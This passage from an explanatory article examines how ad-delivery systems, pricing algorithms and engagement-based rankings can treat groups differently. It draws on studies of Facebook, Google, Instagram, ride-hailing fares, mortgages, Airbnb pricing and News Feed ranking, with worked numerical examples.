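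This explanation can be true even though the website paid almost the same average price per click for men ($0.12086) and women ($0.12087), because an advertiser pays only for the auctions it wins. Suppose the website bids up to 20 cents per click in six auctions for men and six for women. Winning the auctions for men would cost 8, 8, 12, 12, 16 and 16 cents per click, so it wins all six and pays 12 cents on average. Winning the auctions for women would cost 8, 12, 16, 25, 30 and 35 cents, so it wins only the first three and again pays 12 cents on average. The two averages match because the second leaves out the three auctions that were too expensive to win.

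To see why other advertisers might pay more to reach women, Lambrecht and Tucker examined campaigns in which a large retailer of goods such as picture frames and coat racks ran identical ads separately for men and women. Among people who clicked, women were more likely to add a product to their shopping carts, so a click from a woman was worth more to the retailer. National figures also suggest that women are valuable to advertisers, since they controlled an estimated $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion in American consumer spending.

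The researchers then ran similar ads in the United States on three other platforms, and more men than women saw them on all three.

| Platform | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Click rate, men | Click rate, women | Cost per click, men | Cost per click, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's display network | 38,000 | 26,817 | 0.97% | 1.71% | $0.19 | $0.20 |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 0.59% | 0.27% | $0.95 | $1.74 |
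| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | Not available | Not available | Not available | Not available |

The Google results resemble those on Facebook, but Google required keywords, and the researchers chose phrases such as "engineering careers". The people who matched those keywords may already have been mostly men. On Instagram, women were both more expensive to reach and less likely to click, so price and predicted relevance probably both steered the ad toward men. Twitter's figures show a gap in impressions but give little information about its cause.

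### How strong is the evidence for price?

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price suggestive, because they could not see Facebook's algorithm or the competing bids. They also tested only one ad, and they did not vary its price to see whether the audience changed.

Another difficulty is that they measured how often women clicked, whereas the auction used Facebook's prediction of how often women would click. In the worked example, if the platform wrongly expected a click rate of 0.12 percent from women, the website's bid would be worth $0.24 per thousand impressions and would lose to a rival offering $0.25, a price it beats for men. Underestimating women's interest could therefore produce a male audience even if men and women cost the same to reach. Facebook would have had little chance to correct such a mistake from this campaign, because the average group in each country produced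 only three clicks.

Men and women clicked almost equally often (3,570 and 3,507 times), which could mean that Facebook was aiming for equal clicks from each sex and needed fewer impressions to get them from women. Lambrecht and Tucker found no sign that Facebook had a policy of balancing clicks across groups, and the number of clicks differed widely between age groups. Deliberate balancing is therefore unlikely, although Facebook could still have balanced clicks between the sexes alone.

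Their use of suggested bids as a measure of competition has better support. In *Measurement and Analysis of OSN Ad Auctions* (2014), Liu, Kliman-Silver and colleagues concluded that Facebook probably calculated its suggestions from a sample of recent winning bids. They tested this in the Seychelles, which had about 26,000 Facebook users, by running three campaigns with bids far above the usual price. Facebook's suggested bids for the country rose sharply and later fell back. But they also found that suggested bids differed less by gender than by location, interests or age.

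Evidence from outside social media casts more doubt on the idea that women generally cost more to reach. In *What Factors Affect Targeting and Bids in Online Advertising?*, Zeng, Kohno and colleagues (2022) recorded winning bids for ads shown to 286 Americans on ten websites in December 2021. Bids depended heavily on the website and the individual, and the highest were typically for ads for products the person had already looked at. Age, gender and ethnicity had little or no effect. These auctions worked differently from Facebook's, so the results do not overturn Lambrecht and Tucker's.

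### Changing only the budget

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of price by running the same Facebook ad, aimed at the same audience, with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. If women were more expensive to reach, a small budget should reach mostly men, and a larger one should reach more women.

Suppose that on a given day an advertiser can buy up to 4,000 impressions to men at $5 per thousand and up to 5,000 to women at $7 per thousand. If the platform buys the cheapest impressions first, a budget of $10 pays for 2,000 impressions, all of them to men. A budget of $55 pays for all 9,000, and 56 percent of them go to women.

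The experiment produced this pattern in a milder form. Men made up more than 55 percent of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45 percent at high ones. The researchers ran the test once on all American users and once on people matched to randomly generated phone numbers. The share of men fell as the budget rose in both cases, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.73.

The content and intended audience stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. A larger budget also gives the platform more responses to learn from, so the test does not isolate price perfectly. It is still stronger evidence than Lambrecht and Tucker's, because the researchers changed the budget themselves and observed a change in who saw the ad.

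### Changing only the ad

Ali and colleagues next held the budget constant and changed the ad. They targeted adults of any gender in the United States each time, but the audience was more than 75 percent men for a bodybuilding ad and more than 90 percent women for a cosmetics ad.

To find which part of the ads caused the difference in audiences, the researchers removed everything except the web link and then restored the other parts. With only the link, men made up 48 percent of the bodybuilding ad's audience and 40 percent of the cosmetics ad's. Adding the headline and text made little difference, but adding the picture produced most of the gap. When the researchers swapped the pictures of two running ads after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour. Men's and women's click rates did not change significantly, so users' responses could hardly have caused the reversal.

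This suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically and predicting who would like them. To test this, the researchers took five pictures they expected to appeal to men and five they expected to appeal to women, and made them 98 percent transparent. To a person, each looked like a white square, but a computer could still read the image data. Every ad had the same headline, text and link.

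The nearly invisible pictures affected delivery about as much as the visible ones. Across all American users, audiences were about 60 percent men for the masculine pictures and 45 percent men for the feminine ones. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so the difference must have come from Facebook's predictions.

The same thing happened with job ads. Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of work, using five pictures for each: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman and one without people. Facebook does not report the race of an ad's viewers, so they used North Carolina voter records to build a target audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then estimate the racial make-up of each ad's viewers from their locations.

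In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber job ads, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75 percent Black for taxi company ads. The audiences for housing ads differed by race but hardly by gender. White users made up an estimated 49 percent of the audience for cheap houses for sale and 27 percent of the audience for luxury rentals.

Competition from other advertisers cannot by itself explain these differences. The job ads ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so they faced the same competitors. If women had cost more to reach, every ad should have shifted towards men by a similar amount. Predicted relevance is needed to explain why the lumber ads instead went mostly to men and the cashier ads mostly to women.

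The job and housing ads also differed from one another in several ways, so the experiment does not show which feature mattered most. It also does not show whether the predictions were accurate, or whether some of the skew reflected differences in qualifications. Later researchers addressed the question of qualifications by pairing ads for similar jobs. Ali and colleagues do not claim that all lumber ads reach the same audience as theirs.

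Facebook's models learn to predict relevance from past behaviour, but this skew can arise even when the records of that behaviour are accurate. As on the hypothetical job-ad platform, accurate predictions of who will click can favour one sex.

### Why competition may not remove the gap

The economist Gary Becker argued that competition tends to erode discrimination. Suppose men and women are equally productive, but many employers prefer men, so men earn $20 an hour and women earn $18. An employer without this prejudice can hire women, save $2 an hour and undercut its rivals. As more employers do the same, they bid up women's wages, and firms that keep paying more for men lose business.

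Lambrecht and Tucker point out that this argument depends on the disadvantaged group being cheaper to employ. In the advertising market they studied, women were more expensive to reach. At the invented prices in the first example, 10,000 impressions cost $2.50 if they all go to men, but $3.25 if half go to women. Women's higher click rate offsets only part of the difference, since a click costs about 19 cents from a man and 24 cents from a woman. An employer that wants a balanced audience therefore pays more than one that takes the cheapest clicks, so competition on cost favours the unbalanced audience.

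The employers Becker described could also close the wage gap by hiring women, because their own prejudice had caused it. But employers that advertise jobs cannot remove the higher price of women's attention if shops' bids cause it. An employer that bids more to reach women slightly increases the demand for their attention.

Becker's reasoning could still apply when employers choose whom to hire. If most firms miss capable women because they advertise cheaply, a firm that pays 24 cents for a woman's click might find better recruits and earn back the extra cost. But Facebook showed advertisers one average suggested bid for their whole audience, so they would not see the difference in price between men and women unless they looked for it. Even then, they might be unable to act on it. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run the STEM ad as separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected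 it under its rules against employment discrimination.

### What audits found from 2024 to 2026

Platforms have changed since these experiments, so the percentages apply to past systems. For example, Meta agreed in a 2022 legal settlement to adjust how it delivers housing ads. Recent audits still find delivery skew, meaning that the people who see an ad differ from those the advertiser asked to reach, but its size and direction depend on the ad, the platform and the goal.

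Imana and colleagues ran six ads on Meta's system, for hair products, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each had a budget of $20, and the tests were repeated on different groups of people. The researchers calculated the smallest share of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to match the audience available to the advertiser. Without Meta's adjustment, this share was above 10 percent by race in all 18 tests and below 5 percent by gender in 15 of them. The results show that large racial skews were still possible on Meta's platforms, but they do not describe a typical ad, because the researchers chose several of the ads expecting skewed delivery and had to estimate the make-up of the available audience from outside.

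An ad's picture can greatly change who sees it. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) reports a test of 24 Instagram ads, seen by 34,419 users, that differed in the complexion of the person shown and in how the picture was cropped. When the person had a light complexion, women made up 84.4 percent of viewers for the uncropped pictures and 39.2 percent for the cropped ones. For a dark complexion, the figures were 80.3 and 52.5 percent. A uniformly higher price for showing ads to women could not explain such large differences between versions of an ad.

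Political ads show a smaller skew towards men. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 110,000 ads that ran on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European Parliament elections. Men accounted for 54.1 percent of views. Among ads that did not target one sex, the difference between men's and women's shares of the audience was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist parties than for others, or about three more men in every hundred viewers, after adjusting for content, competition, age targeting and country. Populist parties in Europe attract mostly male voters, so Meta's system may have learned to associate their ads with men. But the study was observational and had no auction data, so some unmeasured difference between the parties' campaigns could also be responsible.

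Recent evidence on price comes from *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), a study conducted with an American state agency that used Google ads to offer help to people who owned or wanted to start a business. The agency hoped to reach equal numbers of men and women. From April to November 2024, it ran two campaigns with the same ads, keywords and settings but different objectives. One maximised clicks and the other maximised further activity on the agency's website. Among users whose gender Google had inferred, men received 55.0 percent of impressions in the click campaign and 48.6 percent in the other.

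In early 2025, Corpus and Koenecke targeted men and women separately. In the campaigns that maximised clicks, they spent almost the same amount on each sex, but men received 52.2 percent of impressions, which implies that impressions to women cost about 10 percent more. Price may not be the only cause of the original skew. Men had clicked at a higher rate than women in the earlier click campaign, which could also have led a system that maximised clicks to favour men. Corpus and Koenecke conclude that they cannot separate the causes without seeing inside Google's auctions.

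They also point to a pricing rule that could keep women from seeing charities' ads. Google gives non-profit organisations free advertising but limits their bids to $2 per click. Although the limit is the same for everyone, a charity using this free advertising will reach only men if a click costs $1.90 for men and $2.10 for women.

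## When do pricing algorithms charge some groups more?

Algorithms that price things such as rides, tutoring and loans can charge one group more than another even if their data are accurate and include nothing about race, sex or age. This happens when groups differ in how much they cost to serve, how badly they need the product, or how many other sellers they can turn to.

### The markup rule

Suppose a seller's software looks for the most profitable price. The answer depends on the cost of each sale and on how quickly customers leave as the price rises. Economists measure customers' sensitivity with a number called the elasticity of demand, written here as e. If e is 3, a price rise of 1 percent loses about 3 percent of sales. When e is above 1 and is the same at every price, the most profitable price is

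price = cost × e/(e − 1).

A seller whose cost is $10 per unit should charge $15 if e is 3 and $20 if e is 2. When e is 3, raising the price by 1 percent, from $15 to $15.15, increases the profit on each sale by 3 percent, from $5 to $5.15, but the seller loses 3 percent of its sales, so it gains nothing. When e is 2, a 1 percent rise from $20 adds 2 percent to the profit on each sale and loses 2 percent of sales.

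An algorithm that charges more in places where customers are less sensitive to price can charge one group more on average if more of that group lives in those places. Suppose a pharmacy chain charges $15 in a district with several rival pharmacies and $20 in a district with none. If 20 percent of group A's customers and 70 percent of group B's live in the district without rivals, group A pays $16 on average and group B pays $18.50, even though the chain used no information about either group.

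Urgent need also lowers e, because people in a hurry are less likely to look elsewhere. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, Smalley (2026) reports that the New York City Council has cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing app charged more to passengers whose phone batteries were low. Since need and weak competition both lower e, prices alone cannot show which is responsible. Cost is a separate term in the formula. If serving one group costs $12 instead of $10 and e is 3 for everyone, that group pays $18 instead of $15.

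Whether any of these gaps is bias depends on the standard. If people who cost the same to serve should pay the same price, a gap that comes from need or competition is bias, but one that only covers a difference in cost is not. If everyone should pay the same price for the same product, all three kinds of gap are bias.

### Why AI can cost more in some languages

A difference in cost can itself result from the seller's design choices. Companies that sell access to language models commonly charge businesses by the token. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed list. Engineers usually build the list from character sequences that are common in a large sample of text. If most of the sample is English, many English words get a token of their own, while words in rarer languages break into several pieces.

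Suppose a shop's customer messages take 1 million tokens in English, but the same messages take 2.5 million in another language. At $4 per million tokens, the shop would pay $4 for the English messages and $10 for the others. The price per token is the same, and the gap is explained by the cost of the extra computing that more tokens require. But that cost would be different with another tokeniser.

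This is partly a data problem, since engineers could include more text in the rarer language. But even if the sample exactly matched the customers' mix of languages, a token list that minimised the average number of tokens would favour the language most customers used.

### Tutoring prices by postcode

In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin examined a simple pricing system used by The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company. Customers had to enter their ZIP code, the American postcode, to see the price of online tutoring for the SAT, a college admissions test. In July and August 2015, the researchers collected prices for every ZIP code and matched them with census data for about 27,000 areas. The most expensive package cost between $6,600 and $8,400, depending on the ZIP code.

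Asian Americans were 1.8 times as likely as other Americans to live in areas where the company charged one of its higher prices. ProPublica, which carried out the investigation, reported that they made up 4.9 percent of the population but more than 8 percent of residents in those areas. People in areas with a median household income above $73,632 were also about twice as likely as others to face a higher price.

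Income may not fully explain why Asian Americans were more likely to face higher prices. When Larson and colleagues divided the areas at the national median income, Asian residents were 2.2 times as likely as others to face higher prices in the poorer areas and 1.4 times as likely in the richer ones. Leaving out New York City, where everyone faced the top price, did not significantly change the results. But two income bands are only a rough control, and Asian residents may have lived in the wealthier parts of each band.

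The Princeton Review said its regional prices reflected its costs and local competition, and called any difference in how the prices affected groups "incidental". This may be true. Without figures for those costs and competitors, the study could show that a disparity existed but not what caused it.

### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Fares on apps such as Uber and Lyft depend on the distance and duration of the trip, and they rise when passengers outnumber the available drivers, which the companies call surge pricing. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2020) analysed fares that Chicago required ride-hailing companies to disclose. The data covered 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019. Pandey and Caliskan removed shared rides and incomplete records, which left about 68 million trips.

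The researchers calculated the average fare per mile in each of 1,159 census tracts, small areas with roughly 1,200 to 8,000 residents. They then split the tracts into those above and below a given percentage of non-white residents, and divided the difference between the two groups' average fares by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely fares vary. They repeated this at many percentages and took a weighted average of the results. They did the same for other characteristics and for taxi fares.

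A positive figure in the table means fares per mile were higher in tracts where more residents had the characteristic. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Characteristic of residents | Ride-hailing, by pick-up tract | Ride-hailing, by drop-off tract | Taxi, by pick-up tract | Taxi, by drop-off tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.18* | −0.07* |
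| Below the poverty line | 0.19 | 0.28 | −0.01* | −0.05* |
| Over 40 | −0.66 | −0.69 | 0.04* | −0.52 |
| High-school education or less | −0.24 | −0.15* | −0.05* | −0.41 |

*\*Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.*

Pandey and Caliskan found that ride-hailing fares were higher in poorer and less white neighbourhoods, but taxi fares were not. This suggests that the apps' pricing contributed to the gap, although weaknesses in the taxi data limit the comparison. The data covered only 820 census tracts and included some implausible fares, one of them near $90,000 per mile, so Pandey and Caliskan used a statistical filter to remove outliers.

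Trip length could also affect the results. At one Chicago company's rates of $3.25 plus $2.25 per mile, a one-mile taxi ride costs $5.50 per mile and a ten-mile ride costs about $2.58 per mile. If ride-hailing fares also include a fixed charge, neighbourhoods where people take short trips will appear more expensive per mile even when everyone pays the same rates.

High demand probably explains the higher fares in neighbourhoods with many young or highly educated residents, which had more trips. It does not readily explain the higher fares in poorer and less white neighbourhoods, which had fewer trips. Trips that ended there took longer per mile, so part of the gap may be pay for drivers' extra time. A shortage of drivers could also have triggered surge pricing. Pandey and Caliskan cite an experiment in which drivers in Boston cancelled on passengers with African-American names more than twice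 as often as on those with white-sounding names. If drivers similarly avoid some neighbourhoods, their prejudice will raise fares there even if the algorithm responds only to supply and demand.

The companies may also cause shortages by paying drivers bonuses to work in particular areas, which can draw them away from others. The Chicago data cannot settle the question because they don't include drivers' locations or the number of people who requested a ride but didn't get one.

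### Why neighbourhood averages can mislead

The Chicago records contain no information about passengers, to protect their privacy. Fares were higher in less white neighbourhoods, but this does not show that non-white passengers paid more.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 trips each. In North, white passengers take 80 trips and Black passengers take 20, and the average fare is $2.00 per mile. In South, the numbers of trips are reversed and the average fare is $2.20. If everyone within a neighbourhood pays the same fare, Black passengers pay $2.16 on average and white passengers pay $2.04. But suppose white passengers in South pay $3.00 because they mostly travel at busy times, while Black passengers there pay $2.00. The average in South is still $2.20, but across both neighbourhoods Black passengers now pay $2.00 on average and white passengers pay $2.20.

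The same neighbourhood averages could therefore occur whichever group pays more. Passengers also may not live where their trips start or end. Pandey and Caliskan accept that nobody can infer passengers' characteristics from these places, and their results describe only neighbourhoods.

This was less of a problem for the tutoring study because the company charged everyone in a ZIP code the same price, so where people lived was enough to determine the price they would see. Location still did not show how many people in each group bought the tutoring.

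### Mortgage rates for equally risky borrowers

Mortgage records allow a better test because researchers can compare individual borrowers and largely remove differences in risk. Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, buy many American mortgages and set a price for taking on the risk that borrowers will default. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used those prices to compare borrowers whose loans carried equivalent risk. They chose this standard because they read American fair-lending law as allowing unequal treatment of minorities only when creditworthiness justifies it.

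Latino and Black borrowers still paid significantly higher interest rates than equally risky borrowers from other groups, particularly in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. The researchers put the total cost at more than $450 million a year. In an earlier version of the paper, Bartlett and colleagues (2019) estimated $765 million, with rates 0.079 percentage points higher on loans for buying a home and 0.036 points higher on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, the larger difference adds about $237 a year in interest.

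Online lenders that rely on algorithms had similar pricing gaps to traditional lenders on loans of this kind. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, their gaps were smaller in some periods. Bartlett and colleagues estimated in 2019 that discrimination had led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in online lenders' approvals.

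Replacing loan officers with software may therefore remove their prejudice from approvals without equalising prices. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that the algorithms may charge more where competition is weak, or to people who seem unlikely to compare offers. Both would mean a lower e in the markup rule. The comparison rules out credit risk far better than the neighbourhood studies could, but the researchers offer these explanations for the remaining gap only as possibilities.

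### Airbnb's pricing tool

A pricing algorithm can also affect groups of sellers differently. Airbnb offers hosts a tool that automatically sets their nightly prices. In *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021) studied the tool's introduction at about 9,000 properties in seven American cities. They used software to classify hosts' race from profile photographs. Before Airbnb introduced the tool, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar properties in similar locations.

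Hosts who adopted the tool charged 5.7 percent less on average but earned 8.6 percent more, presumably because they filled more nights. Black adopters earned $13.92 more a day and white adopters $5.22 more, according to the Rotman School of Management, where Mehta works. This $8.70 difference closed about 71 percent of the original racial gap in earnings among adopters. But Black hosts were 41 percent less likely than white hosts to adopt the tool, and the gap grew across all hosts.

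Lower uptake among Black hosts cannot by itself explain why the gap grew. If 100 in every 1,000 white hosts and 59 in every 1,000 Black hosts adopted the tool, the average gain across all hosts in each group would be 52 cents a day for white hosts and 82 cents for Black hosts, so the gap would still shrink slightly. The gap may have widened because hosts who kept setting their own prices lost bookings to adopters who had cut theirs. This would have hurt Black hosts more because fewer of them had the tool. Hosts also chose whether to adopt it, so adopters may have differed from other hosts in ways the researchers could not measure.

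The data suggest that Black and white hosts faced different demand from guests. According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue*, Zhang argued that a tool that ignored race might therefore set the wrong price for both groups. For example, if e were 3 for one group and 2 for the other, a single price would be too high for the first, too low for the second, or both. Ignoring race would not remove the effect of guests who treat hosts differently because of their race.

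### Can different prices help poorer buyers?

Economists often defend personalised pricing by arguing that it can make goods cheaper for people with less money. Suppose a product costs $10 to supply, 100 richer customers would each pay up to $30, and 50 poorer ones would each pay up to $18. A seller that must choose one price makes a profit of $2,000 at $30 and $1,200 at $18, so it chooses $30 and the poorer customers buy nothing. If it can charge each group a different price, it also sells to the poorer customers at $18 and makes another $400, while the richer customers still pay $30.

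But the outcome depends on how many poorer customers there are. With 200 instead of 50, the best single price is $18, which makes $2,400. Personalised pricing would then raise the price to $30 for richer customers and leave it at $18 for poorer ones.

The reply also depends on poorer people being more sensitive to price. They often are, because they have less to spend, but someone without a car may have to use the only shop nearby. The tutoring prices partly fit the economists' argument, because high-income areas were more likely to face higher prices. But in Chicago, ride-hailing fares were higher in areas where more people lived in poverty.

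### What recent investigations show

Most of the recent evidence shows that prices vary between customers, but not that any group pays more. For *Same Cart, Different Price*, a 2025 report on the grocery delivery service Instacart, Groundwork Collaborative and two partner organisations asked 437 volunteers in four cities to add the same items to their baskets at the same time. According to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026), they analysed results from 193 of the volunteers. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with differences of up to 23 percent, and the total for the same basket varied by about 7 percent on average.

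Instacart said it assigned customers to prices at random and did not use personal or demographic data. Random assignment gives members of every group the same chance of a high price, so the tests would not be expected to produce a disparity between groups. But a seller can use such tests to estimate how sensitive customers are to price. Common Dreams reported that Instacart's chief executive had said the tests helped show which product categories customers were more price-sensitive about. If shops then raised prices in the least sensitive categories, households that depended on those products would pay more. The investigation did not test this. Instacart ended the price tests in December 2025.

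The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, is seeking evidence directly from companies. It began in 2024 with eight firms that supply pricing tools or related services. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study* explains that the initial findings came with a warning that these systems could harm historically disadvantaged groups, though no gap between groups had been measured. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Instacart, Delta and Walmart, to explain within 45 days how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. It has not accused them of breaking the law.

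In August 2026, the FTC also proposed to treat some undisclosed uses of personal data in pricing as unfair or deceptive. The proposal would not ban personalised pricing. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* quotes the agency's admission that Congress has not given it the power to ban it in all circumstances.

Some states and cities regulate personalized pricing. A 2025 New York State law requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In June 2026, the state's legislature passed a ban on such pricing, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November. Smalley reports that Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey already have bans, and that Seattle adopted one in October. New York City's council approved a ban on November 12, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exceptions for genuine discounts, such as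 those for students and veterans.

These bans restrict the use of personal data but do not require equal results. Without using personal data, the pharmacy chain in the earlier example could charge every customer the price posted at the local branch and still charge group B $2.50 more on average.

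## How do users' clicks and ratings make a system discriminate?

Users can bring prejudice to a platform even if its owners have none. If they click less often on one group's posts, or give workers from that group lower ratings, a system that relies on those clicks and ratings will treat the group worse. This can happen even if the system has no information about race, sex or religion and the platform has recorded every click and rating correctly.

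### From a response to a decision

Suppose a website lists freelance designers and ranks them by how often clients click on their profiles. Anna and Bella do equally good work, but one in ten clients who would otherwise click on Bella's profile skips it because of her ethnicity. After each profile has appeared 1,000 times, Anna has 50 clicks and Bella has 45, so the site ranks Anna higher. New clients then see Anna before Bella, including those who have no prejudice.

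Sorting can magnify a tiny difference in scores, as the threshold did on the hypothetical job-ad platform. The site might list five designers from Anna's ethnic group, each with a predicted click rate of 5.0 percent, and five from Bella's, each with a predicted rate of 4.9 percent. A client who looks at only the first five profiles would see nobody from Bella's group.

Some platforms also use ratings to set pay. For example, a repair service might pay workers 50 percent of a job's price if they average at least 4.75 stars, and 45 percent if they don't. On a $200 job, a worker with 4.79 stars would earn $100 and a worker with 4.72 stars would earn $90.

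People can also lose their work altogether, because some platforms automatically close the accounts of workers with low average ratings. According to *Resilience through resistance*, 19 percent of taxi drivers and 15 percent of delivery workers on such platforms have had an account deactivated. These figures do not show how many lost their accounts because of ratings, or whether prejudice lowered those ratings.

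A group can lose out even when users' responses favor it. Women who saw the STEM-careers ad clicked on it more often than men did, but fewer women than men saw it. The designers' website is biased against Bella if equally good designers should be equally visible, but not if clients should see the designers they are most likely to click on. An intermediate standard is to show clients the designers they would choose if they stopped to think.

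### Quick choices and considered ones

Agan, Davenport and colleagues argue in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) that systems that learn from behaviour are built on the false assumption that people want whatever they choose. Psychologists have found that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones. Someone who scrolls past a friend's post in a second may be reacting partly to the friend's race, without intending to or holding any view that would justify it. A system trained on such reactions will reproduce a prejudice that the user would reject on reflection, and it should reproduce more prejudice when the reactions are quicker.

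The researchers express this in a simple model. Let u be how much a user values a post. Let g be 0 if the author belongs to the user's own group, and 1 if the author belongs to another group, which they call the out-group. The probability that the user engages with the post is

P(engage) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b × g))),

where b is the strength of the bias, which is greater when people choose quickly. Suppose a user values two posts equally, with u = 2. The chance of engaging with the own-group post is 88 percent. For the out-group post, it is 86 percent if the user chooses carefully and b is 0.1, but 80 percent if the user chooses quickly and b is 0.3. A system that sees only the clicks will conclude that the user prefers the own-group post.

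The system may then spread the bias further. It cannot observe everything that makes a post worth reading, so it predicts engagement from the average for similar posts. An out-group post that users would have liked can be ranked lower because they ignored similar posts. Platforms also combine data from many people, so an unprejudiced user can receive a feed that reflects other users' prejudices.

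### Choosing films in a hurry

To test the effect of haste, Agan and colleagues asked people online to choose four films from a list of 42 and promised them a link to watch one. The films appeared three at a time, each with a real review and a recommender's name. The researchers assigned the names at random to suggest different races and genders, so any effect of the names could not come from the films. They told some participants that they had five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a slow clock.

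The first experiment had 981 participants, roughly representative of Americans by race. The second had 753, all white men, which made it simpler to define a participant's own group. The researchers then trained one algorithm to rank films using the rushed choices and another using the unhurried choices. They tested both on the same people, whose choices they had kept out of the training.

| Choices | Extra chance of choosing a film recommended by the participant's own group | Extra places the algorithm gave such films |
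|---|---|---|
| First experiment, unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | About 1 |
| First experiment, rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 |
| Second experiment, unhurried | 0.8 points* | 1.9 |
| Second experiment, rushed | 0.5 points* | 3.3 |

*\*Not statistically significant. The 1.4-point figure is significant only at the 10 percent level.*

The first experiment fits the theory, since own-group favouritism was about twice as large among people in a hurry, and the algorithm trained on their choices was more biased. The second fits less well because its participants showed no clear favouritism, and the little they showed did not grow when they were rushed. Even so, the algorithm trained on rushed choices again produced the larger gap.

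Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm can make a bias easier to detect because it averages out much of the random variation in individual choices. But a model can also learn a chance pattern from a few hundred people and repeat it in every ranking. The people it ranks lower would still be disadvantaged, but the disparity would not show that haste had made anyone more prejudiced.

The experiments may also have been too small to measure the effect of haste reliably. In the first, rushing increased favouritism by 1.7 percentage points. In a registration for further experiments, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned two new tests with 1,600 white men in each and calculated that a test of this size could detect a difference of 2.1 points. One test would again give rushed participants five minutes and the other would give them only one, because the researchers did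 not know how much time pressure makes people choose automatically.

In another experiment, Agan and colleagues showed some people films in random order and others films ranked by an algorithm trained on rushed choices. The ranked list led to more biased choices, because people tend to start at the top. The researchers call this a "double penalty" because people see less from the out-group and are less likely to choose what they do see.

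### Facebook's feed and friend suggestions

Agan and colleagues then examined two features of Facebook. News Feed ranks posts, including those from a user's friends, and people usually scroll through it quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose less often and with more care. In a survey of 300 American users, people reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over News Feed on all nine measures, although the combined difference was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations.

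In the main American study, 662 users shared their screens in video interviews. Research assistants recorded the order of the first 60 posts in each user's News Feed and the apparent race of the people who posted them. Users rated how much they wanted to see each person's posts on a scale from 1 to 7, so the researchers could compare posts that a user had rated the same. For 436 users, the assistants did the same with the first 60 friend suggestions, but asked how familiar each person was.

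News Feed placed posts from the user's own racial group 1.19 places higher than posts from other groups that the user wanted to see equally. On average, own-group posts in the bottom quarter of users' preferences ranked above other groups' posts in the next quarter up. The researchers detected no such difference in friend suggestions, and the margin of error made an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places unlikely.

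Users' ratings showed no significant preference for posts from their own group. The researchers had not told them that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people asked to guess its purpose mentioned race, which makes it less likely that users were hiding their prejudices. The advantage for own-group posts remained after the researchers accounted for posts from family members.

Users' behaviour differed from these stated wishes. Among 104 users, own-group posts made up 44.7 percent of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9 percent of the ten they had most recently reacted to or commented on. A double penalty would produce this pattern, though Facebook can observe more than reactions and comments.

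In India, the researchers repeated the study with 200 users and compared Hindus and Muslims, whom the assistants identified from their names. News Feed placed posts from the user's own religious group 1.11 places higher than equally wanted posts from the other group. For friend suggestions, the estimated difference was about a fifth of a place, not distinguishable from zero, but the sample was small enough that the true difference could have been as large as 0.84 places.

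### Can two features isolate one cause?

The two audits found a disparity in whose posts Facebook made visible in two countries with different social divisions. They give weaker evidence that quick choices caused it, because News Feed and People You May Know differ in many other ways. News Feed ranks new posts from people the user already knows, while People You May Know ranks possible friends and can use information such as the number of mutual friends. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of automatic behaviour and that they cannot know exactly how Facebook's algorithms work.

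The measures also differed, because users said how much they wanted to see a post but only how familiar a suggested friend was. A white user whose school and neighbourhood were mostly white may know few Black people. A system that suggested only people she knew would suggest few Black people, but comparing equally familiar people would reveal no bias. The audit also examined only the order of the first 60 suggestions, so it could not detect bias in who reached that list. Finding no bias in the order of friend suggestions therefore does not show that the feature treated groups equally in every respect.

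To isolate the cause, Facebook could randomly assign users to two otherwise identical versions of News Feed, one trained on quick responses, such as pauses while scrolling, and the other on slower ones, such as written comments. The film experiment came closer to this design, but it was small and its results were mixed.

### Would considered choices be fairer?

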